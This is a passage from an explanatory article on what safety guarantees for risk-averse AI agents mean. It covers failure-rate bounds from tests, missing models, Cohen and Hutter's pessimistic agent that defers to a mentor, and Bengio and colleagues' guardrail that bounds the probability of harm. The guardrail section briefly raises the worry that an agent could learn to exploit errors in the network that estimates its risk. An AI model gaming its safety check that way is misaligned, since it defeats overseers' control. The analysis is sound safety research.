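| What varies | Meaning of "safe with 95 per cent probability" |
|---|---|
| Runs in one environment | 95 drives in 100 end without a crash |
| Models in the posterior | Models in which the policy meets its limit have 95 per cent of the posterior probability |
| Possible datasets | The method would give a correct limit for 95 per cent of the datasets it might have received |
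| Held-out cases | The alarm caught 95 per cent of the dangerous cases in a test set |
| Single steps | Each step is safe 95 per cent of the time |

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) clearly states a guarantee based on held-out data for a power-grid controller. The controller switches to a conservative backup when epistemic uncertainty passes a threshold. The designers set the threshold using held-out calibration states in which the learned policy did much worse than a reference policy. With a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent, the backup would cover about 95 per cent of those states. The paper specifies that the rule controls coverage of the calibration states, so expecting the same coverage in a changed grid requires a further assumption.

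The reliability of each step is also a poor guide to the reliability of a whole run. If every step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a run of 50 steps succeeds 60.5 per cent of the time when failures are independent, and 99 per cent of the time when the steps all fail in the same runs. Lin and colleagues make this point about language-model agents. In their experiments, averaging over all stages of a run could hide overconfidence that appeared only in late stages.

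### No failures in a thousand tests

A measured failure rate avoids many of these problems because it doesn't depend on the agent's own estimates. Suppose a taxi completes n independent test drives without a crash. The highest crash rate p that would still produce such a record 5 per cent of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 drives without a crash, the upper limit on the taxi's crash rate is about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A taxi with that crash rate would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one crash in its next 1,000 drives. To bring the limit down to one crash in a million drives, the taxi would need about three million drives without a crash.

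On three of the five terrains, Wang and colleagues' robot succeeded in all 100 episodes. They report the success rates without a confidence limit, but by the formula the failure rate on each of these terrains could still be about 3 per cent. Picking out the three perfect results after seeing the data would also mislead, since the robot failed six times in the 500 episodes across all five terrains.

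The formula requires independent tests. If a taxi makes 100 drives on each of ten roads, and each road either always causes a crash or never does, the 1,000 drives contain only ten independent tests. The limit then rises to 26 per cent, even for new roads of the same kind.

Deployment must also resemble the tests. If 1 per cent of real drives take place in snow and the tests included none, the tests can't rule out a crash rate of 100 per cent in snow. The upper limit on the overall crash rate is then about 1.3 per cent, of which 1 percentage point comes from snow. More dry-weather tests could reduce only the other 0.3 points.

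Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) that evaluations which find no bad behaviour provide no safety guarantee. That is right when conditions differ from those tested, but too strong when they match.

### An environment outside every candidate

An agent that keeps many models can still omit the true one. Suppose a die contains a loose weight, so that it never shows a six in its first 100 rolls and shows a six on every roll after that. A gambler considers only the two workshop dice, one that never shows a six and one that shows it a third of the time, and so assumes that the odds stay constant. After 100 rolls without a six, the gambler gives the second die a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ and bets confidently against a six.

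Bayes' rule can't correct this mistake, because a model with zero prior probability stays at zero. Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth when the true model isn't among them and the data are independent draws from one source. Those candidates can fit the data well and still be wrong about a danger that doesn't appear in the data.

Ensembles and varied simulators have similar gaps. Löhr and colleagues' classifier can allow every probability distribution over a list of classes. It then guards against the worst class on the list, but it still can't account for a disease that isn't listed.

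An engineer can check whether the data are very improbable under every candidate, which would show that something is missing. This check works only if the missing effect already shows up in the data. The loaded die's first 100 rolls fit one of the gambler's candidates perfectly, so the check would have found no problem.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, respond by giving an idealised agent an enormous class of models, which can include every computable environment. The agent selects models in order of posterior probability until their combined probability exceeds β, then plans for the worst of them. It hands decisions to a mentor, who could be a person or a policy already known to be safe, mainly when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the agent's own pessimistic plan would.

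Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let μ be the true environment and E an event such as driving into a river. The class also contains a twin of μ that behaves identically until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, both models predict the data equally well, so the ratio c of their probabilities never changes. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E is then worth zero in the worst case, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least:

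1 − (1 − β) / (c × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment. If w(μ) = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 95 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the effective prior considerably.

The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even recognise it, which is an advantage over a constraint that covers only listed harms. The agent can also outperform its mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns more, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

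The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the agent's model class, and that a program can identify the event within set limits on time and memory. Preventing a catastrophe altogether also requires a mentor who won't cause it. The same pessimism can block harmless new actions, such as taking a useful new route. Cohen and Hutter concede that the agent is intractable unless its model class is very simple, and that their performance results hold only as time approaches infinity.

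### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues instead put an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm. A guardrail, a program that checks each action, can reject any action whose bound is too high. The guardrail ranks theories of the world by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction a of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If a is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every action at every time.

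For the taxi's uncertain route, the average crash chance is 2.5 per cent, but the dangerous model predicts 25 per cent. A guardrail with a maximum of 3 per cent would accept the route if it used the average and reject it if it used the cautious limit. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.1 for the dangerous model, a must be below 0.005. If a is only just below that, the dangerous model drops out after eleven crash-free reports. A dangerous route would produce eleven such reports 4.2 per cent of the time, which is within the permitted 5 per cent. The probability in this guarantee is explicitly over the data that the true environment could have produced.

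Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a game with ten options, in which an unusually high reward ends the game with an explosion. When a was small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When a was close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the posterior. The true theory was always among the candidates, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it is missing.

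Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities failed often if it allowed each action a 10 per cent chance of harm. Over 25 actions at that level, the chance of an explosion is 93 per cent. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require a limit of about 0.2 per cent per action.

A wider class of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also requires more caution. With a million equally probable theories and δ = 0.05, a must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, so a theory with very little support can block an action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with the amount of computation needed to compute posteriors. They also worry that an agent could learn to exploit errors in a neural network that estimates the risk.

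### When ordinary risk aversion is enough

Such extreme caution would be wasteful for an agent with plenty of relevant evidence. Suppose a taxi fleet has driven one route 100,000 times and crashed 1,000 times. Each drive returns 10 without a crash and −90 with one, so the average return is 9, while the CVaR at α = 0.05 is −10. The standard error of that CVaR is only about 0.6, so randomness matters far more than the remaining error in the estimated crash rate, and a method that penalised only ignorance would miss nearly all of the danger.

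A well-tested simulator can justify ordinary CVaR in the same way. In Prasad's control corridor, where risks were visible and training was ample, an agent choosing by learned CVaR found the safer action at least 99 per cent of the time. The case for RAMAC and similar methods is strongest when the records cover the actions their policies will take and represent the tail well.

The defence depends on the source of the data as well as the amount. A hundred thousand drives on one route provide little evidence about another, and a change of tyres or traffic can make old records less relevant. A simulator also needs testing against the real system in the conditions where the agent will work.

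### Questions for a safety claim

A claim that a risk-averse agent is safe should answer four questions. The table gives possible answers for a taxi.

| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Which distribution does the risk measure use? | Total damage per drive, pooled over ten models |
| What data does it come from? | 40,000 recorded drives in one city, with no snow, and 1,000 separate test drives without a crash |
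| Over which models does the claim hold? | Models that fit the records and give each road a constant crash rate |
| What did the designers assume to be impossible? | Brake failure, floods and deliberate attacks on the sensors |

With these answers, an operator in a snowy city can see that the test result doesn't apply there, and a mechanic can object that brakes do fail. The last answer will always be incomplete, because designers can't list dangers they haven't imagined. They can still list what the agent's state leaves out, which outcomes have zero probability in every model, and which conditions they never tested.
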